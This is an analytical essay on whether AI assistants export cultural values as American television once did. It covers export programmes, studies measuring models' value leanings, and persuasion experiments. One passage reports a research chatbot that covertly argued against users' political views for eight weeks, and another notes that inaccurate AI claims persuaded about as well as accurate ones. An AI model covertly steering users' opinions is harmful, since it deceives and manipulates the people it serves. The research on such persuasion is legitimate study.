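An AI company's market share depends on whether one measures use or revenue. A company can lead in website visits and trail in revenue, much as Latin America received the most hours of American television but did not pay the most for it. A free assistant used by half a country would have almost no share of the market by revenue, yet it could easily matter more for the export of values than a paid one, because people who would never pay for advice may still ask for it.

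Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers. Downloads are the usual measure for these models, but probably the weakest of all the measures. One company can download a model once and serve ten million people with it, while an automated test system may download the same model every night and serve nobody. If Chinese models lead in downloads, this is good evidence that engineers like them, but much weaker evidence that the public in those engineers' countries talks to them.

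The share of English in training text measures what goes into a model, not who uses it. UN Geneva reports, without giving a source for either number, that nearly half of the training data for major models is in English, although only 20% of the world's people speak it at home. Both numbers are plausible, but comparing them proves less than it seems to. Indians, Nigerians and Swedes write a great deal of English, so English text is not all American or British in outlook. Many people who speak another language at home write in English at work. A model may also draw on its English text when it answers in Swahili, in which case the English share would understate the influence of English. The figure is mainly useful as a warning that the supply of text is as uneven as the supply of television programmes was.

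### Governments as sales agents

The American government promotes AI exports openly. In July 2025 an executive order required the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). The programme supports "full-stack" packages, in which one group of suppliers provides a foreign customer with hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications for fields such as health care and education. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes the programme as a largely overlooked part of that summer's AI plan.

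The US government cites American values when it promotes AI exports. When the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's export agency, invited proposals for the spring of 2026, its head, William Kimmitt, said the programme would help ensure that the world's AI infrastructure is "built on American technology, standards, and values". Chips and data centres don't advise users, so any such values would have to come from the models and applications in a package, such as an AI tutor for schools.

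Companies had submitted 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The chosen packages may get government advocacy, access to federal finance and faster export licences. By November the department had picked 33 consortia, one of them involving the software company Salesforce, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). By then the programme had been renamed, and the "SI" in its new name stood for "super intelligence".

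The AI Exports Program may not change the flow of American AI very much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that it could approve deals the industry would pursue anyway. In that case, American AI would have reached the same customers without the program, and the official language about values would have little practical effect.

The US government also restricts some exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced limits on the use of advanced American chips over the internet by customers who are barred from buying them. It also commits the United States to "the global adoption of American technology". Washington did not distinguish between television exports to promote and exports to restrict in 1972, when it opposed satellite rules as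 a threat to the free flow of information, according to the film journal Jump Cut.

American governments also helped film and news companies abroad, usually by removing obstacles. The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 let companies combine for export in ways that antitrust law would otherwise have forbidden, and in 1945 the Hollywood studios used it to form a joint export association. The AI consortia loosely resemble that association. In the 1978 negotiations at UNESCO, the State Department consulted media companies closely, and William Attwood of the newspaper *Newsday* took part on the American side. Charles William Maynes, the official in charge, told the same television programme that a text legitimising state control of the media would "violate our own values". Maynes also offered help with training journalists and access to Intelsat satellites for broadcasts to rural areas.

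American officials also appealed to American values in the earlier media disputes. Maynes meant a rule for the trade, that states should not control the press, and left the content to the companies. Under the AI programme, officials choose which packages to back, and the programme attaches the values to the product itself. This makes it easier for a receiving government to call the product political, which seems to work against an export agency's interests.

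China has relied more on giving models away. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, calls for international cooperation on open-source AI and for help to developing countries, and Chinese companies have released many of their best models with open weights. The two governments are competing. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump to name dozen AI firms as 'national champions'* reports on a further American plan to help companies expand overseas against Chinese rivals. A free model appeals to a ministry with little money, though somebody still has to pay for the computers that run it. Trade statistics will tend to understate China's share because a free download isn't recorded as a sale.

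### How an assistant differs from a broadcast

Everyone in Lima who watched the American police series *Kojak* saw the same episode, and a censor or a critic could watch it first. An AI assistant writes each answer for one person. Two sisters in Lima who ask about their ageing parents may get different advice, and no official will see either reply. A slight default lean towards independence is therefore harder to notice and might be clear only across thousands of answers, so researchers have to ask the same question many times before they can say what an assistant tends to do.

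Users can also instruct an assistant, whereas television viewers could not ask for changes to an episode. A user can ask for advice that takes family duty as given, and a local company that builds a service on a foreign model can include the same request in the hidden instructions for every conversation. The advice may then reflect values that differ from the model's defaults, though users who have not noticed a default have no reason to override it.

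The receiver of an open-weight model can also alter the model itself. Latin American television allowed a smaller change, dubbing. Buyers watched American pilots at a two-week screening in Los Angeles each May, and the programmes that sold well enough were dubbed in Mexico before they reached the rest of the continent. Dubbing changed the language but not the plot. An engineer in Nairobi who trains a Chinese model on new examples can try to change what it recommends as well as the language it uses. Varis would have readily counted a dubbed American serial as American. It is harder to say whether the altered model is a Chinese import or a Kenyan product, and a download count records only the original.

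For these reasons, a flow count is less informative for assistants than it was for television, and it was never very informative about values. Swedish television in 1977 broadcast 33 hours of imports a week. A researcher who sorted the programmes by subject found that Britain supplied 30% of the imported violence, nearly as much as the United States, which supplied 33%. The hours alone would not have shown this, or whether the programmes presented violence approvingly, since a police series can contain a lot of shooting and still present law enforcement favourably.

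Aggarwala's best example was the phrase "white massacre", which Western media used for a civil war in Zaire that killed about 100 whites and, by the figures Aggarwala had heard, about 500 blacks in May 1978. Aggarwala did not think the wording was deliberate, but that a journalist in a hurry had chosen a phrase that would suit a Western audience. A count of news flow would include the report as one more story from Africa, which would even improve the balance. Nor would the count show whether a reader in Lagos accepted or rejected the phrase.

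## Which values AI assistants express by default

Researchers usually study the values an assistant expresses by giving it a survey. They take questions already asked of national samples, tell the model to pick one of the listed answers, and compare its choices with each country's. The method costs little, since a few hundred requests are enough to compare a model with a hundred countries. Most objections to it stem from its treating the model as a human respondent.

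### From survey answers to a score

Suppose a researcher asks for ratings from 1 to 5 on three statements: that adults should choose their own careers, that divorce can be justified, and that children should obey their parents. The model answers 4, 3 and 2. Population A averages 4, 4 and 1, and population B averages 2, 5 and 2. Each set of ratings has a mean of 3, and subtracting it leaves centred ratings of (1, 0, -1) for the model, (1, 1, -2) for A and (-1, 2, -1) for B. A common measure of resemblance is cosine similarity, where *m* stands for the model's centred ratings and *p* for the population's:

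$$\cos(m,p)=\frac{\sum_i m_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

For population A, the top line is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 and the bottom line is √2 × √6, or about 3.46, so the similarity is about 0.87. For population B, the top line is -1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so the similarity is 0. A score of 1 means the two patterns of relative agreement are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and -1 means they are reversed.

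Without centring, the model would score 0.97 against A and 0.87 against B, and both populations would look like close matches simply because every rating is a positive number. The measure ignores strength of feeling, so a model with centred ratings of (2, 0, -2) would get the same scores. When there are few questions, a small change in one rating can also shift the scores a lot. If the model had rated divorce 4 instead of 3, its similarity to A would rise to 1 and its similarity to B to 0.5.

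### Where survey studies place the models

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) published the best-known early result in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, and later extended it to newer models. They asked five of OpenAI's GPT models the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. The researchers then measured the straight-line distance on the map from each model to each of 107 countries and territories.

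The values the five models expressed were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was a distance of 0.20 from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 3.95 from Ghana and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression. They varied much more on the traditional–secular axis, with no trend over time, so "Western" describes their position on self-expression better than their position on the traditional–secular axis.

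The prompts told each model to answer as "an average human being" or something similar. GPT-4o's answers were therefore estimates of what a typical person would say, and they came out close to those of a typical Finn. That error is revealing, but it is not quite the same as a value default. The choice of countries also matters, because a model's nearest neighbour can change just because a country has been dropped from the map. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) rebuilds the map with newer models but includes only 88 countries, mainly because several European ones lack complete data.

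*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compares models' answers to 144 questions with public opinion in 66 countries. The researchers asked each model what percentage of people would choose each option, then measured how far those percentages would have to shift along the answer scale to match a country's real ones. A score of 1 is a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for both Egypt and Myanmar.

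DeepSeek-R1 also scored 0.89 for Chile, which shows a problem with such rankings: a country whose opinions are close to the world average will look close to almost any moderate model. Liu and colleagues therefore checked how well the average of all countries matched each one. Compared with that baseline, DeepSeek-R1 fitted American opinion about as well as expected and several other rich countries better than expected. It fitted Chile and most developing countries worse than expected. Tao and colleagues found a pattern in the same direction, although the two studies used different questions, models and measures.

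*Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026) sorted World Values Survey respondents into five types by their personal values. The most common type, with 37% of respondents, combines independent thought with a taste for new experience and is most concentrated in English-speaking countries and East Asia. The models instead resembled a small minority who score high on self-direction but extremely high on power. The studies therefore agree that models favour self-direction, but they do not agree that models resemble a typical person in any country.

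### Advice to users in ten countries

People ask assistants for advice more often than they ask them to fill in surveys. In early 2026, Jeripity Venkata put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using prompts that covered ten countries. Besides the eldest child's, the dilemmas included an arranged marriage to someone the user feels nothing for, a husband who expects his wife to give up her career, and a manager whose decision the user thinks is wrong. Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a figure for the country, taken from the World Values Survey, from each score.

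On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figures. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, while for Japan the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist. By topic, the gap was widest for the wife's career and the arranged marriage, at about 1.8 points each. Advice about the manager leaned slightly the other way, towards deference.

These gaps are unreliable because the study misstates the subject of four of the five survey items. The World Values Survey questionnaire gives the actual wording.

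| Survey item | Label in the study | What interviewers asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | how important religion is in the respondent's life |
| Q31 | Obedience | whether men make better business executives than women |
| Q45 | Divorce | whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing |
| Q71 | Authority | confidence in the government |
| Q75 | Gender | confidence in universities |

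The study therefore compared advice about a wife's career with public confidence in universities, and advice to the eldest child with opinions about male executives. The error seems to go beyond the labels. On the "authority" item, China has the most collectivist score possible and Mexico the most individualist. That pattern makes little sense for deference at work but fits well with trust in government, which Chinese respondents report at very high rates.

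The Japanese exception has a further problem, because the study puts Japan at 5, the individualist extreme, on the items for four of the ten dilemmas. No answer can score above 5, so on those four the advice could only match Japan or come out more collectivist. This ceiling is a simpler explanation for the result than the one Jeripity Venkata offers, which is old stereotypes of Japan in the training data. Nigeria has the opposite problem on the two marriage dilemmas, where its score of 1 made the advice almost certain to look more individualist. Only one dilemma, a religious event that clashes with a career opportunity, has a correctly labelled item that also fits its topic. The average gap on that dilemma was close to zero, but an average over ten such different countries could hide large gaps in both directions.

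The scores for the advice do not depend on the survey. One of the judging models, DeepSeek-V3, also rated how strongly each answer favoured personal autonomy. Claude and GPT-5.4 averaged about 4.6 out of 5 and Gemini about 4.4, and the scores were high for all ten dilemmas. Family orientation averaged 2.8, a little below the midpoint. These numbers are the best part of the study, although no human checked them and the judging model may be biased. The dilemmas are also worded in ways that encourage sympathy for the users, who hate their degree "deeply" or "genuinely need help", and many older relatives in Lagos would also tell someone who has been anxious for a year to see a therapist.

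### What the language of the question changes

The same model can express different values in different languages. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes tests of GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Both models put more weight on individual goals in English and on group goals in Chinese. When asked to help choose an insurance slogan, GPT preferred "Your future, your peace of mind" in English and a version about the family's future in Chinese.

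The evidence is mixed on whether asking a model questions in a country's language brings its answers closer to that country's opinions. Esin Durmus and colleagues tested this in 2023 with GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. According to Liu and colleagues, translating the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not make the answers of Anthropic's model Claude more like those of people who speak these languages. Liu and colleagues tested more models and languages and found an improvement in over 82% of 240 comparisons. To measure a model's opinions, Durmus and colleagues used the probabilities it gave to each answer, while Liu and colleagues asked it to state percentages. The gains Liu and colleagues found were modest. For China, the average score rose from 0.81 in English to 0.84 in Chinese, and GPT-5 matched German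 opinion no better in German than in English.

In the advice study, the direction of the shift between languages depended on the model. When the user had named a country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist on a five-point scale in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference. These comparisons do not use the faulty survey items. The shifts are small, but an eldest child in Delhi could get slightly different advice by switching from English to Hindi.

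In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 political and social topics. In each language, every model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell each model's favourable passages from its hostile ones, then used it to place the neutral passages on a scale between them. This avoids comparing the models with a foreign survey, because each model's own passages define both ends of its scale.

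The neutral passages shifted with the language on every topic. Of the systematic variation, 62% involved language, 26% topic alone and 12% the choice of model. No language leaned the same way on every topic. Two languages could be far apart on democracy but close together, or in the opposite order, on another topic. The pattern was similar across models, and the average of ten models predicted the eleventh fairly well. But it matched national values in the World Values Survey no better than chance, so what a model picks up from Thai or Arabic text does not seem to closely match what Thais or Egyptians tell interviewers.

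Systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% came from differences between passages in the same language, on the same topic and by the same model, and mostly reflected how the request was worded. Each prompt had only one translation, so some of the apparent effect of language may come from the translator's word choices. Swapping near-synonyms within a language moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model.

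By contrast, *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) found that language had little effect. It gave eleven models the same everyday scenarios in English and Russian, each with two acceptable options. Changing the language shifted the average model's answers by only about 3 percentage points, and the ranking of the models stayed much the same. In an earlier study by the same team, with different questions, language often mattered more than the choice of model. A long political passage leaves more room for a language's habits of phrasing than a choice between two options does, which may explain part of the disagreement. *GYROval* also tested only two languages, which is a much weaker test than sixteen.

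### The case against measuring values this way

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether a model's survey answers stay the same when only the layout of the question changes. They gave five models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, varying whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to answer with an option's number or its text. These changes, which a person would barely notice, often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

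Khan and colleagues found similar instability in a task closer to real use, in which models compared job application letters written in more individualist or more collectivist styles. Ratings changed when the models had to give reasons first, and on some dimensions when they judged as a career coach instead of a hiring manager. The researchers also tested whether positions on a few cultural dimensions predict positions on the rest, and found that they barely do, for models or for countries. For example, a model that gives typically Dutch answers about divorce may not do so about authority.

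Khan and colleagues tested a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. The original experiment made the model choose between saving people in one country and people in another. Khan and colleagues also got unequal values when they forced a choice, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o picked it every time, for all eleven countries. The model may still have a slight leaning that appears only when it has to choose, but the result shows that a forced choice can make a very weak leaning look like a ranking of human lives. An assistant giving advice is rarely forced to choose in this way, because it can set out both sides.

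The order of the answer options can also affect which one a model chooses. Didenko and colleagues review an experiment on ordinary test questions in which the model LLaMA-30B chose A 35% of the time and D only 16%, although the correct answers were evenly spread. This bias lowers the score on a factual test, but a values survey has no wrong answers, so the bias doesn't show up in the score and can be mistaken for an opinion. The usual remedy is to ask every question with the options in each order and average the results.

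A second objection is that questionnaire answers predict behaviour poorly. In one study that Didenko and colleagues review, the correlation between a model's answers to a values questionnaire and the values in its free-text responses to situations was typically 0.04, practically none. In two others, stated values correlated with a model's rating of related actions, or with its choices in a donation task, at about 0.3 or less. Tao and colleagues themselves warned that people's survey answers correlate with what they do, but a model's may not. Some researchers have therefore moved to scenarios. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) turns the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into situations and uses the probability of each response to place the model on the map. This is closer to how people use an assistant, but the model is still choosing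 between two prepared options rather than giving advice.

The third objection is more basic. Human scales may not measure the same thing in a model as in a person, or may not measure anything at all. Good questionnaires include reversed items, so that someone who agrees with "I like to make my own decisions" should disagree with "I prefer others to decide for me". Meyer and colleagues, whose work Didenko and colleagues also review, gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. In people, scores on the normal and reversed items had a strong negative correlation, as expected. In the models the correlation was strongly positive, so a model that agreed with one kind of item tended to agree with the other. Habits of responding explained 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

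Not everyone accepts that human value scales fail when applied to models. Some researchers have recovered the usual structure of human values from models' answers, though only with certain prompts. Human surveys have measurement problems too. One analysis found that most of an index of "emancipative" values, such as autonomy and equality, does not measure quite the same thing from one country to another. This makes the distance between a model and a country harder to interpret.

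### Relative order and absolute position

Models can keep their rank order even when all their scores change, which is the best reply to the charge of instability. Didenko and colleagues tested this with GYROval, using 20 models and 224 scenarios. They varied the topic and the model's role: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf or judging another person's behaviour. The average share of secular or emancipative choices rose from 57% when the models acted as agents to 80% when they judged others. Yet the ranking of the models was more consistent than chance would predict in every test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in all four roles.

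The reply is only partly successful. The models' rankings in different roles correlated at 0.65 on average for obedience against emancipation, but at only 0.35 for religious against secular values. Some models in the middle of the table moved by 9 to 14 places. The researchers didn't test rewording, which had the largest effect in the 16-language study. They also kept the options in a fixed order, and the secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios they could classify. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore look liberal and rank high in every role, regardless of what the options said. The researchers report that a pilot found no substantial order effect, but they don't say how large the pilot was.

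A ministry in Abuja could use a ranking to learn that one assistant is more secular than another, but even a perfectly stable ranking would not show whether either is far from what Nigerians think. The export dispute is about that distance, which depends on absolute scores, and those change with the format.

The evidence shows which way models lean more clearly than how far. They lean towards self-expression on the Inglehart–Welzel map, towards self-direction in the comparison with types of respondent, and towards personal autonomy in advice. These methods have different weaknesses, so a shared error is unlikely to explain all three results. In the 16-language study, all 11 models also argued more readily for gender policies, migration and environmental policies than against them. The label "Western" fits fewer of the results than it seems to, since those on religion and tradition vary from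 model to model and the advice about the manager was fairly deferential.

The wide gap between Finland and Jordan is probably real, because Tao and colleagues found it in model after model. Differences of a few hundredths between countries, or between two assistants, could easily come from the layout of the questions. None of these studies reliably measures how far an assistant's advice is from the views of people in a particular country. To measure that, researchers would also have to put the eldest child's dilemma to people in Lagos and Delhi and score their advice the same way as the assistant's.

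## Whether foreign television and AI assistants change people's values

Herbert Schiller, whose 1976 book *Communication and Cultural Domination* gave the cultural imperialism thesis its standard form, began with institutions. According to *Reconsidering Cultural Imperialism Theory*, a review of the debate, Schiller proposed that a society joins the modern world system when its ruling group is "attracted, pressured, forced, and sometimes bribed" into shaping institutions to suit the dominant countries. A government that replaced public broadcasting with an American-style commercial network would fit that description even if no viewer changed their mind. People usually take the thesis to be about effects on audiences, such as a family in Lima that watches American serials for years and comes to want what the characters want.

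Schiller and many of the governments at UNESCO still expected the media to spread consumer values, so most of the research has been about viewers.

### Objections to the thesis

In the 1980s Tamar Liebes and Elihu Katz showed an episode of *Dallas*, an American serial about a rich Texan oil family, to small groups in Israel and asked them to retell and discuss it. The groups were Israeli Arabs, Jewish immigrants from Morocco, kibbutz members and recent immigrants from Russia. They gave quite different accounts. In the episode Sue Ellen leaves her husband and moves in with her former lover and his father, but one Arab group said she had gone home to her own father. The Russians tended to look for the producers' message and distrust it. Liebes concluded that the idea of one American message being imposed on viewers everywhere was "simply not valid".

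The study is good evidence that viewers interpret a programme through what they already believe, but weaker evidence that the programme leaves their values unchanged, because Liebes and Katz did not measure anyone's values before and after years of viewing. For example, a Russian immigrant who mocked the plot could still have begun to want a house like the one on screen.

Schiller made a similar reply in 1989, writing that nobody had claimed a single plot works like an injection. He argued that programmes spread a general outlook, such as consumerism, that they may never state. He later added that a viewer's reaction to *Dallas* might come from half-remembered images in a dozen other places, so a researcher can't isolate one programme, or even a group of them. This is a fair criticism of the *Dallas* study, but it makes the thesis very hard to test, because no result could count against it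 if no set of programmes can be separated from the rest.

In 1991 the British sociologist John Tomlinson objected to the concept of cultural imperialism itself. He argued that writers who use "media imperialism" as a synonym for it assume, without showing, that the media are central to culture. He also doubted that a nation has a single culture to defend, and thought that critics often blamed America for changes that come with modern life in general. Salaries, cheap flights and video calls may have done more than any serial or chatbot to weaken the duty to stay for the eldest child who has an offer abroad. Countries that bought more American television in the 1970s were often urbanizing and industrializing at the same time, so someone who simply compared values over time could easily blame the wrong cause.

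Joseph Straubhaar objected that audiences prefer programmes close to their own culture, which he called cultural proximity, and will watch national ones if the local economy can pay for them. The review cites Televisa in Mexico and Globo in Brazil, which made 78% and 80% of their own programmes and dominated their home markets. This preference limits how much foreign television people see, but not how it affects those who see it. It also requires a local alternative, which is less common with AI assistants.

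### Measuring the effect of foreign television

Researchers were slow to collect data on the effects of foreign television. *Cross-Cultural Broadcasting*, an early review, called the lack of studies "firmly rooted in data" the overriding fact about its inquiry. Elasmar (1993) reviewed the social-scientific studies for a dissertation on satellite broadcasting and judged them too sparse and too varied in method to support a solid conclusion. Elasmar and Hunter then conducted a meta-analysis of 177 studies from 1965 to 1994 and found "very weak effects" on viewers overall. Only 11% of the studies had used cultural imperialism as their theory. A meta-analysis is limited by the quality of the studies it combines, and Elasmar and Hunter pointed out that even the weak effects might reflect reverse causation, if people who already like foreign ways seek out foreign programmes.

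In research on television, a weak effect typically means a correlation of about 0.1 on a scale from -1 to 1. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, so viewing would account for 1% of the variation in people's attitudes. The other 99% would be associated with other factors, such as age, schooling, religion and careless answers.

Even a correlation of 0.1 can describe a difference that people would notice. Suppose that half the adults in a town watch foreign serials, and that half of all the adults think a wife should keep her job after marriage. With that correlation, 55% of the viewers would think so, against 45% of the others. If the serials caused the whole gap, they would have changed the mind of one viewer in ten, but the correlation doesn't show whether they caused it.

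In *Exposure to foreign media and changes in cultural traits*, Disdier, Head and Mayer (2006) studied the names French parents gave their babies instead of using questionnaires. Names that appeared in television shows, films or songs were about five times more popular than other names. Most of that gap arose because writers tend to pick names that would be popular anyway, not because the media influenced parents.

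The three economists later reported in VoxEU that, in a simulation without foreign media, at most 5% of French babies born from 1967 to 2002 would have had a different name. The effect on some names was much larger. A media appearance raised the popularity of a name new to France by 62%, but had no effect on a name that people associated with the over-thirties. Jason was absent from the official French statistics before 1969, when the actor Jason Robards appeared in *Once Upon a Time in the West*, and *Beverly Hills 90210* made the name much more popular in the 1990s. However, names are a matter of taste, and parents who choose an American name do not necessarily raise their child in an American way.

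The economists also cite a 2007 Pew Research Center survey. In France, people who thought the spread of American ideas and customs was bad outnumbered those who thought it good by 4.5 to 1. Yet those who liked American music, films and television outnumbered those who did not by 1.9 to 1. People can consistently hold both views, much as drivers can enjoy their cars and dislike traffic. Each viewer's choice may slightly harm everyone else, so viewers' willingness to watch does not fully answer the complaint about American influence.

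### When television did change values

The best evidence that television can change values comes from places that received it at different times. In *The Power of TV* (2009), Robert Jensen and Emily Oster followed women in 180 Indian villages for three years, during which 21 of the villages got cable. After cable arrived, women there were less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife, expressed less preference for sons, reported more say in household decisions and had fewer children, compared with women in villages where access to cable had not changed. Cable companies do not pick villages at random, but Jensen and Oster found no sign that attitudes in these villages had already been changing faster. Some women may only have learned which answers sound modern, but that would not explain the fall in births.

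A similar study of Brazil, *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012) by Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea, used the gradual spread of Globo's signal across the country. Of the main female characters aged 50 or under in Globo's evening soap operas, 72% had no children and another 21% had one. Where the signal arrived, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about half a percentage point, or roughly 5%. Parents who could receive Globo were also much more likely to name babies after characters in that year's soap operas.

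The influential programmes in both countries were mostly domestic. The most popular shows on Indian cable were Indian serials, often about city families, and Globo made its own soap operas. La Ferrara and colleagues found no significant effect on births when SBT, a rival network that relied on imported shows, reached an area. SBT started only in 1981 and may have had less left to change, but the result fits poorly with the cultural imperialism thesis. Viewers may take more from characters who seem like themselves. If so, their preference for such characters limits the influence of foreign programmes and makes them more open to domestic ones, which can spread values from a capital city to villages in the same country.

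Foreign values may be harder to recognize in an AI assistant than in a television show. *Dallas* looked American even when it was dubbed, but a foreign model that answers a question about the user's own parents in fluent Hindi may seem much more local than its default values are.

### What people write with an assistant

An assistant could change how people express themselves, what they think about a particular issue, or the values behind their opinions. One of these can change without the others. For example, a writer may accept a suggested phrase about "work-life balance" without thinking any differently about work, and a voter may come to support a new tax without caring less about family duty.

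Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the export of culture. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write, in English, short pieces about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote unaided, while others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept one by pressing a key. The first food the model suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

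Suggestions supplied about half the text of the Indians' essays and 42% of the Americans'. They also made the two groups' writing more alike, raising the average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical. A simple classifier identified the writer's country correctly for 90.6% of unaided essays and 83.5% of assisted ones. For the email to the boss, which doesn't mention festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not much better than chance. The Indians' writing moved towards the Americans' natural style more than the reverse. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain this, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

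The assisted writing also lost some local detail. One unaided writer described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while an assisted one wrote about family gatherings, gifts, happiness and warmth. An unaided account of biryani mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg and date chutney, while an assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices", a cliché Vashistha complained about to Axios.

There is much less evidence that the suggestions changed what people liked. Sushi appeared in three essays that Indians wrote with suggestions and in none that they wrote without them, but nearly the same share of Indians chose Christmas as their festival with suggestions (5 of 36) as without (3 of 24). The similarity result is also less certain than its statistics suggest, because the researchers counted thousands of pairs of essays as separate observations, although only 118 people wrote the essays.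 Participants filled in a values questionnaire, but the researchers used it only to check that the two nationalities differed, which they did on eight of the ten values. Self-direction, which models tend to favour, was one of the two exceptions, so these Indians, who take online work in English, may have been closer to the model than most other Indians are.

Agarwal and colleagues did not follow the writers afterwards, so they cannot say whether anyone kept the style once the suggestions stopped. But a change in how people write can matter even if their own views stay the same, because other people read the text. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without help from one of three leading models, and the help distorted readers' impressions of what the writers thought. *AI-Mediated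 Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) tested nine models on drafting social media posts or polishing existing ones, and found that they introduced biases in particular directions. LinkedIn already offers a tool for polishing posts. If a model slightly shifts the opinions expressed in a million posts in the same direction, their readers will see a different balance of opinion.

### What people think about an issue

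Writing with a biased assistant can also change the writer's opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. These participants' posts and later survey answers leaned towards that side. The assistant only completed sentences and never debated, so the experiment comes closer to testing a value default than most persuasion studies do.

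Unlike viewers of *Dallas*, users of AI assistants can argue back, but they seem to do so less than they would with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued against participants' views on matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they thought an AI's position was fixed and saw little point in disputing it. The active viewers whom Liebes and Katz described may therefore be less active when they use a chatbot.

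*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly AI can persuade people when persuasion is the whole purpose of a conversation. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. This is probably because the AI wrote more, at 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

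AI models also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

All these experiments ensure that the persuasive conversation takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) did not ensure this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them then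 had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When answers to a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month were treated as votes, the covert argument shifted them by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points. Measuring the open conversation's effect as a share of variance makes it look misleadingly small. An effect of 0.36 standard deviations is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.18, or 3% of the variation in attitudes, yet it accompanied the 21-point shift in votes.

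The covert chatbot did badly partly because it rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. Passing remarks are also not very persuasive. Even among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users also rated the covert version as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

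Neither figure can be applied directly to value defaults. The covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring up its subject, whereas someone who asks whether to take a job abroad has already raised the subject, and the whole reply is about it. This should make a default more influential than a passing remark. But an assistant that gives advice is not trying to convert anyone. Users also seem less likely to notice a default than they were to notice the arguments about basic income, since the default would have been there from the first day.

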